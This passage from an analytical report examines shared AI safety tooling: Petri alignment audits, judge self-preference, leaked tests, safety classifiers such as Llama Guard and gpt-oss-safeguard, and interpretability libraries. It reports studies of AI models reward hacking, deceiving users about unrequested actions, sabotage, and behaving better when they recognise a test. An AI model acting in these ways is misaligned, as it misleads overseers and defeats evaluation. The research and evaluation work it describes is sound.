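Gautam and colleagues also ran Petri 2.0 on the same scenarios. Its general score for concerning behaviour almost perfectly separated ordinary models from copies modified to remove their tendency to refuse, and the target model affected the score much more than the auditor or judge did. So Petri can produce meaningful comparisons if the settings stay fixed. But this was an easy test, because a model that has lost its ability to refuse differs far more from the original than two leading commercial models are likely to differ from each other. Only about a third of Petri's default dimensions were useful for comparing models in this setting.

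Small changes in what the auditor knows can have large effects on scores. Slater and colleagues tested four pairs of auditor and target for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. In one pair, the average score rose from 1.7 out of 10 when the auditor had no extra material to 6.1 when it could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. A short description of the benchmark, without any records, produced most of this effect across the four pairs.

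Giving the auditor a real codebase to draw on had the opposite effect. The average reward-hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs scored near the bottom of the scale with or without the codebase. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions. They ran only about 20 audits for each combination, so their results are better evidence that the setup matters than of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

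Commercial models can also refuse audit work, or their developers' systems can block it. Slater and colleagues first chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but it refused so often that they replaced it with three open-weight models from Chinese developers. OpenAI's systems blocked some of GPT-5.6 Sol's auditing work as a possible cybersecurity risk, except when the auditor had the codebase. A developer whose model serves as auditor or judge can therefore limit what other organisations test, even if it has no role in maintaining Petri.

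Running more audits does not remove these problems. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports 1,500 Petri audits for each of several ways of filtering training data, with GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge. The mean scores ranged only from 2.82 to 3.04 out of 10. The 1,500 audits covered just 15 types of failure, and results within each type tended to be similar, so they provided less independent information than 1,500 unrelated audits would. Most of the differences between the main filtering method and the alternatives were too small to distinguish from zero.

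### Do judges favour their own developer's models?

A judge that favours its own developer's models would be a particular problem for a tool that competitors share. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studies this bias using models that both answered medical questions and ranked the answers. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did. The judges favoured answers from other models in their family by about the same amount. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges seem to respond mainly to something in the answers, such as their style.

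A detailed rubric may not reduce the bias much. Removing the rubric in the medical study did not weaken the bias, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research in which judges favoured models from their own family even when they used a rubric. It also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, regardless of developer.

Some of this apparent favouritism may be accurate judgement, since a strong model's answers may be better than a weak model's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for failing to separate bias from real differences in quality. The medical study avoids part of this problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer.

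*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, also provides evidence against a large effect in safety testing. It uses three leading models as judges and tests those same models. *CAREBench* found no strong tendency for judges to report fewer failures by models from their own family, and the comparison between models was similar under each judge. A judge that looks for specific harmful content may have less room for favouritism than one that ranks medical answers by quality. Petri's rubric includes both fairly concrete dimensions, such as cooperation with harmful requests, and vaguer ones, such as how concerning a transcript is overall.

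Anthropic tests whether its models grade transcripts more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient, the first Claude model to show this bias since Opus 4.7. The test would not detect leniency towards Claude's style in a judge that doesn't know who wrote the transcript.

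Petri 2.0 averages scores from judges made by three companies, which limits the influence of any one judge but could still favor those companies' models. Suppose each judge scores its own developer's models 0.03 too favorably on a scale from 0 to 1. After averaging, Claude, Gemini and GPT models would each gain 0.01, while Grok and Kimi models would gain nothing. That advantage would be small on most dimensions, but it could affect the order of the models on sycophancy, where all scores in Anthropic's first trial were below about 0.04.

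### Anthropic as the tester of its rivals

Anthropic publishes comparisons in which it tests its own models alongside those of other developers. In the first trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of GPT-5. In the Petri 2.0 comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed about equally well, and both did better than the other models. Anthropic singled out Grok 4 for deceiving users, often by taking an action nobody had requested and then misrepresenting it when questioned.

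Anthropic continued this practice in its reports on Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, which both have a section called "External comparisons using Petri". The Mythos Preview report compared an early version of the model with others, including Grok 4.20, and placed the early version at or near the front on safety measures. Grok 4.20 has therefore been through at least two Petri-based audits, one by xAI and one by Anthropic, which used different scenarios.

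Anthropic has published some results that do not favour it. It reported that GPT models were the least likely to take drastic action without being asked, and that recent Claude models said they were in a test far more often than Gemini 3 Pro did. The code and scenarios are public, so a competitor that doubts a result can rerun the comparison.

The choice of test is not neutral, even though the code is public. Anthropic wrote most of the scenarios and defined the dimensions. It suggests that seed writers try drafts on several models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehaves more readily. Seeds chosen this way may be especially good at exposing the weaknesses of older Claude models. This could disadvantage newer Claude models if they share those weaknesses, or favour them if Anthropic has since corrected them.

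Settings that look purely technical can matter too. In the Petri 2.0 comparison, Anthropic ran its own and OpenAI's models without extended reasoning to see a wider range of behaviour. A developer could reasonably object that its customers use the model with reasoning switched on.

Gautam and colleagues argue that a scoring tool is more credible for purchasing decisions if none of the tested companies controls it. But an independent tester still depends on those companies for access. AISI could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5. AISI did not record GPT-5 mentioning that it might be in a test, but Souly and colleagues caution that they had less chance of seeing such remarks from GPT-5 than from Claude.

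### Leaked tests and models that recognise them

A public test can end up in the training data of the models it is supposed to measure. AI developers collect much of their training text from public websites, and that text may include Petri's seeds, published transcripts and articles about both. A model could learn from this material that a certain situation is a test and which response the testers want.

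Petri's auditor writes a new conversation each time, which offers some protection against a model having memorised a transcript, but the model may still recognise the premise. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, five months after Anthropic published the 181 seeds, so their training text could have included the seeds unless Anthropic filtered them out. Anthropic says it tries to minimise overlap between its training data and its alignment tests.

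Developers can also deliberately train on similar scenarios. xAI, for example, penalises bad behaviour during training, sometimes in environments it designs to provoke that behaviour. This is a legitimate way to improve a model, but if a developer trained and tested a model on the same scenarios, a better score might show only that the model had learned how to respond to them. xAI does not report training on its audit scenarios.

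Keeping scenarios secret reduces the risk of leakage but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Anthropic has an internal behavioural audit, and *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary, describes Petri 2.0 as a public version of the method that allows comparison across developers. The more a developer relies on private tests to decide whether a model is safe, the less the public scores reveal about that decision.

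A model can also recognise a test that it has never seen before. AISI found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of AISI's scenarios without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning. For an early version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Google DeepMind's researchers saw this in most cases where Gemini recognised a test, but sometimes Gemini misbehaved because it had concluded that the test required it to show skill at deception.

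For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a check that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, the check and the rewritten seeds cut Claude models' remarks about being in a test by a median of 47%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions, apparently because they missed opportunities that were now less obvious. Some of the apparent improvement in behaviour therefore came from making the test harder to notice.

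Models still judge Petri audits to be much less realistic than real conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues, who received most of their computing power from Anthropic, showed models pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the models would pick the audit about half the time. With unmodified Petri, Claude Opus 4.8 picked it in 2% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 1%. The researchers then had the auditor revise each message several times, using advice from a copy of the target on making it more convincing. This raised the figures to 7% and 6%.

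The more realistic audits raised scores for concerning behaviour for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lowered them for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced much of GPT-5.5's original score to drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator after being ordered to ignore documented wrongdoing. The realistic audits rarely created that situation. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests when they came up gradually within routine work.

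Lindner and colleagues found that Gemini's sabotage rate tended to fall close to zero when they made scenarios more realistic and removed hints that encouraged misbehaviour. Because they made both changes, their result does not conflict with the higher scores that Ahlqvist and colleagues found for some models. However, a developer can lower its reported rate by improving its test without changing its model.

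## Safety classifiers and the definitions of harm they carry

Adopters of Petri tend to keep its code and replace its scenarios and rubric. A safety classifier can be harder to adapt this way, because its developer may have trained a definition of harm into the model itself. A company that installs such a classifier applies the developer's rules to its own users.

How much adopters inherit the developer's definitions of harm depends on the classifier's design. A fixed-taxonomy classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, learns a list of harms in training. A policy-reading classifier, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, takes the adopter's written policy as part of its input.

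### How the two designs work

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a taxonomy, which lists kinds of harm, from risk guidelines, which determine what is acceptable within each kind. To train the first Llama Guard on both, Meta took opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had published for harmlessness research. One of Meta's models wrote responses, and Meta's red team (staff who probe models for harmful behaviour) labelled the messages and responses. The dataset had 13,997 messages, of which 3,915 concerned criminal planning and only 89 concerned suicide or self-harm.

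Llama Guard can classify a user's message and a model's response separately. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the question safe and the response unsafe, with the category code for criminal planning.

gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about how the adopter's policy applies before it gives a verdict, and the adopter can read this reasoning. But OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can include invented material that doesn't reflect the policy the adopter supplied. The model also needs more time and computing power than a small classifier, and OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better.

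### One reply, two classifiers

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure medicine. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some of these medicines less effective, and suggests asking the pharmacist about an alternative.

The pharmacy's software submits the exchange to Llama Guard 4 with a list of 14 categories. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, project-free-llama's copy of the model's documentation, contains Meta's definitions. The "specialized advice" category covers responses that contain specialised medical advice, with no exception for accurate advice or for pharmacies. The classifier could reasonably label the reply unsafe, and the pharmacy's software would then block it.

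With gpt-oss-safeguard, the pharmacy first writes a policy. The policy might allow general information about drug interactions if the reply refers the customer to a pharmacist, and prohibit advice to change a prescribed dose. The classifier should label the reply safe under that policy. If another pharmacy prohibited all discussion of drug interactions, the classifier should label the same reply a violation.

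The pharmacy could also adapt Llama Guard by rewriting the category descriptions in the prompt, as Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains. Meta trained the original version to classify content only by the categories it received. In some training examples, Meta removed the category that the content violated and changed the correct label to "safe".

Classifiers therefore differ in how firmly they fix a definition of harm. Llama Guard applies Meta's definitions unless the adopter changes them, while gpt-oss-safeguard gives no verdict until the adopter supplies a policy. An adopter that rewrites Llama Guard's categories also has less evidence that the classifier will work well, because, as *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out, it was trained and evaluated within one taxonomy.

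### From Meta's list to a shared list

The first Llama Guard had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Inan and colleagues called this a sample taxonomy and said that no single standard existed. They also found that the lack of a standard made classifiers hard to compare. Google's Perspective API, for example, scored toxicity and had no equivalent of Llama Guard's illegal weapons category.

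Later versions of Llama Guard replaced Meta's list with one from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Llama Guard 4 has 13 categories based on the MLCommons list, plus one that Meta added for abuse of tools that run code. MLCommons's own safety benchmark, AILuminate, grades AI models on 12 hazards, which overlap with Llama Guard 4's categories but aren't identical to them.

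The definitions changed along with the category names. Under the 2023 guidelines, if a user expressed an intention to self-harm, any response without links to health resources counted as inappropriate, even if it was entirely supportive. Llama Guard 4's definition covers only responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm, so a supportive response without links would comply. A service that upgraded without reading the definitions would have changed its policy on self-harm.

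When Meta adopted the MLCommons consortium's list, it gave up some control over the categories but helped to spread them. Others have since used them for their own reasons. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) bases a small classifier on the AILuminate hazards so that it can be compared with other classifiers on the same scale. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard that could have used any definition of harm. It used the one in Meta's classifier, in a policy made up of MLCommons categories under the heading "LlamaGuard 4 Policy Categories".

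The taxonomy is thus closer to being a de facto standard than any of the classifiers. It provides only part of the comparability expected of a standard, because two developers can use the same category but disagree about which content violates it. Inan and colleagues warned of this in 2023. The Llama Guard 4 documentation still omits comparisons with competitors, on the grounds that their classifiers typically follow other policies.

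### Maintenance after Meta's closed turn

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new AI unit, without open weights. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, described the model as more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Organisations that had built their filtering on Llama Guard had reason to wonder whether Meta would keep supporting it.

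Meta partly reversed course within about four months. In August it released a smaller open-weight model, which Hugging Face welcomed in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). In October it released a much larger one, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta's more advanced Muse Wonder remains proprietary.

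The return to open weights did not immediately bring a new Llama Guard. In August 2026, the navigation menu on the *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page of Meta's developer documentation listed the new Muse models but still offered Llama Guard 4, from April 2025. Adopters can keep running that version, and its results will not drift, because its weights are fixed.

A safety classifier can become less accurate as the facts it relies on change. According to Meta's documentation, classifying content about defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date factual knowledge. A classifier from 2025 lacks reliable information about the candidates and voter registration rules for a 2027 election, so it will get worse at recognising false claims about them. Its accuracy on erotica and threats should decline more slowly. An adopter could retrain the model, subject to Meta's licence, but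 would then have to pay for work that Meta used to do.

Llama Guard 4 misses many violations. In Meta's test of English text, it caught 69% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. Across seven other languages, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%.

### Who uses these classifiers

Several large companies have released their own classifiers, including Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. NVIDIA fine-tuned its classifier from one of Meta's general-purpose Llama models, according to NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, and Meta's licence terms still apply to the classifier. NVIDIA therefore depends on Meta's weights even though it did not adopt Llama Guard.

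Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third, intermediate label between "safe" and "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) argues that a choice between only two labels works poorly for services with different tolerances. A children's service could block content with the intermediate label while a news forum allowed it. Adopters can therefore choose how strict to be, but Alibaba still decides which content gets that label.

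Download figures are a rough and incomplete measure of use. The available counts come from OpenAI's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, Hugging Face's own listings, and PromptLayer's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B*, which repeats a figure from Hugging Face.

| Classifier | Downloads | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, smallest version | 3.1 million | June |
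| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 42,900 | April |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 50,400 | April |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 5,595 | August |
| Llama Guard 3, image version | 2,490 | June |

PromptLayer describes the Qwen3Guard figure as a total since release, while OpenAI's figures cover a month, so they are not directly comparable. The Llama Guard figure is for a minor version and is weak evidence about the family as a whole. Downloads also measure copies rather than use. An automated system may download the same model hundreds of times, while a company that downloads it once may filter millions of messages. The count for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard fell by almost 90% between April and August. A few heavy downloaders stopping could explain this as easily as a general loss of interest. Even in April, OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss-20b had about 170 times as many downloads as the safeguard model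 of the same size.

Businesses that deploy AI can also use a classifier without downloading it. The internet company Cloudflare runs Llama Guard 3 for its customers, and Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* lists a price of $0.484 per million input tokens (words or parts of words). If each check took 500 tokens, a million checks would cost about $242 plus a small charge for output. For a small service, this is far cheaper than collecting and labelling its own data. Microsoft's catalogue offers both designs, listed as *Llama-Guard-3-8B* and *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, but catalogue entries don't show how many customers use a product. Discord and the safety company SafetyKit were among the early testers of gpt-oss-safeguard.

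Researchers use the classifiers heavily, often to compare new ones against. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which studies what happens when the policy for an image changes, tests Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 alongside general-purpose models. *CorrectGuard* (2026) studies how to predict when a filter will be wrong, and finds that the classifiers it uses, from IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI, differ substantially in accuracy.

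There is much less public evidence that rival frontier developers filter their own products with Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard. Microsoft offers a competitor's classifier to customers, which is different from relying on it. The number of competing classifiers suggests that large developers prefer to build their own. The model of two labs would predict this when network effects are weak, as they are here, because a filter protects a company's users equally well whether or not its competitors use the same one. Petri has two documented rival adopters and has gone further towards becoming a shared tool among frontier developers.

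### OpenAI keeps a more accurate version

gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of an approach that OpenAI uses internally in a tool called Safety Reasoner. To compare them, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. The table shows these scores alongside F1 scores on two public datasets. F1 combines the share of violations that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

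| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

A classifier with a multi-policy accuracy of 46.3% can still be right about most individual policies. If a test has five policies and errors on them are independent, a model that is right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right about 47% of the time, and one that is right 88% of the time would do so about 53% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but in this example the internal version's six-point lead in multi-policy accuracy corresponds to a lead of about two points on any one policy.

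The gap is also small or absent on the public datasets. OpenAI's internal test may favour Safety Reasoner if OpenAI developed that model on similar policies. An adopter with different rules could find a larger or smaller gap.

A company that uses gpt-oss-safeguard cannot claim the same protection as OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total computing power in some launches. It uses small, fast classifiers to select content in areas such as biology, then reviews that content with Safety Reasoner. An adopter gets one component of this system and would have to build the rest. OpenAI can also use improvements immediately, while adopters have to wait for it to release them.

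Keeping the better model to itself gives OpenAI a modest advantage over adopters, but not control over them. OpenAI cannot withdraw or weaken the copies adopters already have. It could affect them most by letting the open model fall behind, which would matter less to an adopter that could switch easily.

### How defaults return

OpenAI says the developer using gpt-oss-safeguard "always decides what policy to use". This removes OpenAI's most direct influence over how adopters define harm, but adopters still have to write a policy, and many would rather not start from scratch. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules.

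In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies for services with teenage users. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI wrote them with advice from Common Sense Media and everyone.ai. A representative of Common Sense Media said the policies would help set "a meaningful safety floor across the ecosystem".

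If many services adopt the policies unchanged, OpenAI will have written the working definition of acceptable content for their teenage users. A drama teacher's app that helps students rehearse *Romeo and Juliet*, for instance, might need an edited roleplay policy that allows the love scenes and sword fights. A company with a lawyer or a safety team would probably notice the problem, but one that chose the policies because it lacked such staff might leave students with an app they can't use to rehearse the play.

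OpenAI lets adopters edit, translate and extend its safety policies, and use them with other companies' reasoning models. It calls the policies a starting point and says that they do not contain all of its internal rules. It released them through a community run by ROOST, an organisation that develops open tools for online safety, and invites contributions there. everyone.ai has written its own policy on how models behave towards young people, covering risks such as overreliance. OpenAI has influence here because it did the work first, and others can compete with it by doing comparable work.

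Other policy-reading classifiers come with default policies. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier for text and images that accepts new rules but starts with a full taxonomy, whose categories include political sensitivity and animal abuse. Adopters can narrow or replace the taxonomy, but those that do neither apply the developers' view of which political content is sensitive.

Training also influences how a classifier labels content, but this is harder to see. No policy can define all of its terms, so what counts as "graphic" or "encouraging" depends partly on what the classifier learned in training. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts, and gpt-oss-safeguard makes the same approach available to others. Two adopters whose policies had identical wording would get the same labels even if they understood "graphic" differently. If they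 noticed, they could correct this by adding definitions and examples.

Current models are also unreliable at following unfamiliar policies. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading general-purpose models and five policy-reading classifiers, and found that they had particular trouble when one rule depended on another or when a policy defined new concepts. An adopter therefore has a reason to stay close to familiar categories, even if categories of its own would suit its users better.

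### Adapters and the cost of switching

An adapter is software that gives different products a common interface. It is a type of converter, which Farrell and Simcoe list as one path to compatibility. Mozilla.ai, a company set up by the Mozilla Foundation, publishes an adapter called any-guardrail. Programs can use it to send content to Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard and receive results in the same format, with a field that shows whether the content is acceptable.

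The adapter leaves the choice of policy to the adopter. Its documentation for OpenAI's model, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, lists the policy as a required input with no default. Written policies are also fairly easy to move between models. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on filters that stop confidential data from leaking through coding assistants, ran the same policy file unchanged on gpt-oss-safeguard and on models from Meta, Mistral and Anthropic. An adopter that keeps its rules in such a file can reuse them when it changes supplier.

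Switching classifiers can still take work. Llama Guard returns a code for each category the content violates, while the adapter reports only a general policy violation from gpt-oss-safeguard. A service that handles threats differently from spam would need to reorganise its checks before switching. The *Qwen3Guard-Stream* page warns that one version of Alibaba's classifier won't run with the newest major release of a common software library.

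With an adapter, an engineer can change classifiers in an afternoon, but checking that the new one makes acceptable decisions on the service's own content may take weeks. Mozilla.ai tested gpt-oss-safeguard on two sets of harmless prompts designed to look harmful, and the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of one set and 44% of the other. A service that switched based on the first result alone could block many more legitimate users than it expected.

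Easy switching limits what Meta or OpenAI could gain from wide adoption, because a developer that neglected its classifier or changed the terms for new versions would lose users. It also reduces the need for a shared classifier. Adopters keep their policies when they switch classifiers, so the people who write widely used policies and taxonomies may have more lasting influence than the developers of the classifiers.

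### When many services make the same mistake

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from agriculture, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farm grows the same crop.

Suppose five discussion sites each use a filter that wrongly blocks 10% of harmless posts about recovering from self-harm. If the filters' errors are independent, the chance that all five sites block a given post is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same filter with the same policy, they block the same posts, so one in ten of these harmless posts can't be published on any of the sites.

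An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose five different filters all wrongly block the same 5% of posts, and each makes enough independent errors on the rest to bring its total error rate to 10%.

| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared | Same filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five sites block a harmless post | 0.001% | 5% | 10% |
| At least one site blocks it | 41% | 28% | 10% |

Each site is equally accurate in all three columns. Sharing a filter concentrates the errors on fewer posts, so more authors are never wrongly blocked, but some are wrongly blocked on every site. If the sites share only half their errors, a block on all five is about 5,000 times as likely as it would be with independent errors. Having several suppliers therefore gives much less protection if their products make the same errors.

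The same numbers apply to harmful posts that a filter misses. With independent filters, 41% of harmful posts would get through on at least one of the five sites. With a shared filter, only 10% would, but those would get through on all five. The shared filter does better if a single publication does most of the damage, as with someone's private address, and worse if the damage grows with the number of sites, as with a fraud that reaches new victims on each one. A correction to a shared filter also helps every site that installs it.

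*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether sharing components leads to the same people receiving bad outcomes from every decision-maker. Sharing training data reliably had this effect. Results for models built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended heavily on how developers adapted it. Services that run gpt-oss-safeguard with very different policies may therefore share fewer errors than services that all use Llama Guard's default categories.

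Developers of safety classifiers draw on many of the same public datasets, so classifiers from unrelated companies can learn from some of the same examples. Meta used Anthropic's harmlessness data for the first Llama Guard, and the same data is among the sources for a small classifier based on AILuminate's hazard categories.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) provides evidence that safety classifiers share weaknesses. On material based on Instagram's rules, the classifiers it tested had an average F1 score of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Existing taxonomies may partly explain the gap. None of Llama Guard 4's 14 categories specifically covers impersonation, although some cases would count as fraud. A low average score makes it more likely that the classifiers miss the same posts, but doesn't prove it.

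Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed theoretically that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each of them alone. Their main example is employers screening job applicants. The result does not apply directly to content filters, because employers compete for the same applicants, whereas several sites can accept the same post.

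The research on "model multiplicity" that *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses is more useful for adopters. For many tasks, several models are equally accurate overall but classify individual cases differently. Where this is true of safety classifiers, services could use different ones without losing accuracy, and an author wrongly blocked on one site would have a better chance on another.

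Shared errors can also distort safety testing. If a company filters its model's responses with Llama Guard and then uses Llama Guard, with the same settings, to count the harmful responses that remain, the count will be zero, because the classifier has already labeled every remaining response "safe". The company would need a different judge, preferably one trained on different data, to learn how many harmful responses got through.

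MLCommons reduces this risk by combining several models to score responses in AILuminate. *AILuminate* (2025) reports that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were among the models considered. The combination can correct one model's mistakes if the others do not share them. If they all overlook the same kind of impersonation, a tested model that produces it could still get a good grade.

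## Interpretability libraries as shared research equipment

An interpretability library helps researchers see how a model arrives at an answer. A developer that uses a rival's library may end up studying the models and using the methods that the rival chose to support. But it doesn't take on the rival's definition of harm, because the library includes no policy on what a model may say.

Most of the analyses described here need code for reading and changing a model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. TransformerLens and nnsight provide this code. They also need a dictionary, an auxiliary model that translates activations into features, or candidate concepts, such as "Texas". Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a collection of dictionaries. Anthropic's circuit-tracer combines such code with dictionaries to trace which features led to an output.

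### How a dictionary works

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a common type of dictionary, converts an activation into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the two steps with equations that amount to:

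features = *f*(*W*₁ × activation + *b*₁)

reconstruction = *W*₂ × features + *b*₂

The function *f* removes negative values. Training sets *W* and *b*, favouring accurate reconstructions that use few features. For example, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a dictionary for an 8-billion-parameter model that turns 4,096 numbers into about 64,000 features and keeps only the 50 or 100 largest.

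A transcoder is a similar dictionary that predicts the output of one of the model's processing steps from that step's input. Researchers can therefore replace the step with the transcoder and follow a computation from feature to feature.

### One analysis, from prompt to intervention

Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, gives an example using the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lin runs Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can use circuit-tracer without installing it. An analysis of this prompt has five steps:

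1. The researcher enters the prompt, and the model predicts "Austin".
2. The software records the activations at each layer, and transcoders convert them into features.
3. circuit-tracer calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the likeliest next words. To make this calculation exact, it holds fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word.
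4. The researcher discards the weaker links and labels the remaining features by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly. Here the labels suggest a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "capital" to "Austin".
5. The researcher changes a feature and sees whether the answer changes as the labels predict.

The model answered "Texas" when Lin suppressed the "capital" features, and "Albany", the capital of New York, when Lin suppressed the "Texas" features. Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". Lin considers such results strong evidence for the proposed path, but not proof.

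The path is also incomplete. In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint post from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the small Gemma model they studied also has shortcuts that lead straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". They warn that the method explains one prompt at a time, and that the transcoders sometimes miss so much of the computation that researchers cannot trace the important steps.

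Circuit tracing can also give a misleading picture. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but circuit tracing of addition finds features that resemble entries in a lookup table. If most researchers used circuit tracing, many could make the same mistake.

### Who builds and maintains the tools

| Tool | Purpose | Built by | Maintenance and releases |
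|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Reads and changes activations | Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, 2022 | Jonah Larson since February 2026; version 3.0 in April 2026 |
| SAELens | Trains and loads SAEs | Joseph Bloom and other contributors | Joseph Bloom and David Chanin |
| Gemma Scope | Dictionaries for Google's Gemma models | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind; Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 |
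| circuit-tracer | Traces, displays and changes features | Anthropic Fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, 2025 | Hanna was still adding features in April 2026 |

circuit-tracer was a joint effort from the start. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in its fellowship programme wrote the library with Anthropic mentors, and Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, built the web version. Lin announced version 0.2.0 in August 2025. The package page for *circuit-tracer* offers version 0.5.0, but that package comes from a fork, so the number may not match the original project's latest release.

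The two AI developers' tools rely on the independent ones. circuit-tracer uses TransformerLens by default and offers nnsight as a slower, experimental alternative that works with more models. On the model page for *Gemma Scope 2*, Google tells users to load the dictionaries with SAELens, and the SAELens documentation uses a Gemma Scope dictionary as its example. This gives users of either Gemma Scope or SAELens a reason to try the other, which is an indirect network effect.

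These libraries depend heavily on a few people. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer describes taking over TransformerLens part-time after a conversation with Bloom. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) explains that Meyer later needed to step back. The independent projects also have ties to the AI developers, since Nanda now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

TransformerLens changes fairly predictably between versions. In version 3.0, Larson removed one function and one optional setting that the project had marked for removal in 2.0, and says that code written for 3.0 will work throughout the 3.x series. The update can still cause version drift, because earlier versions rearranged a model's weights by default when loading it and the new loading system does not. The rearrangement hardly affects the model's predictions but changes some of the internal numbers that researchers study.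 Researchers can turn on a compatibility mode to reproduce older work.

### Use by rival developers

The clearest case of a rival using circuit-tracer comes from Meta. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and used circuit-tracer's code to map how the model produced each step of its reasoning. They then trained a classifier to recognise faulty steps from the structure of these maps.

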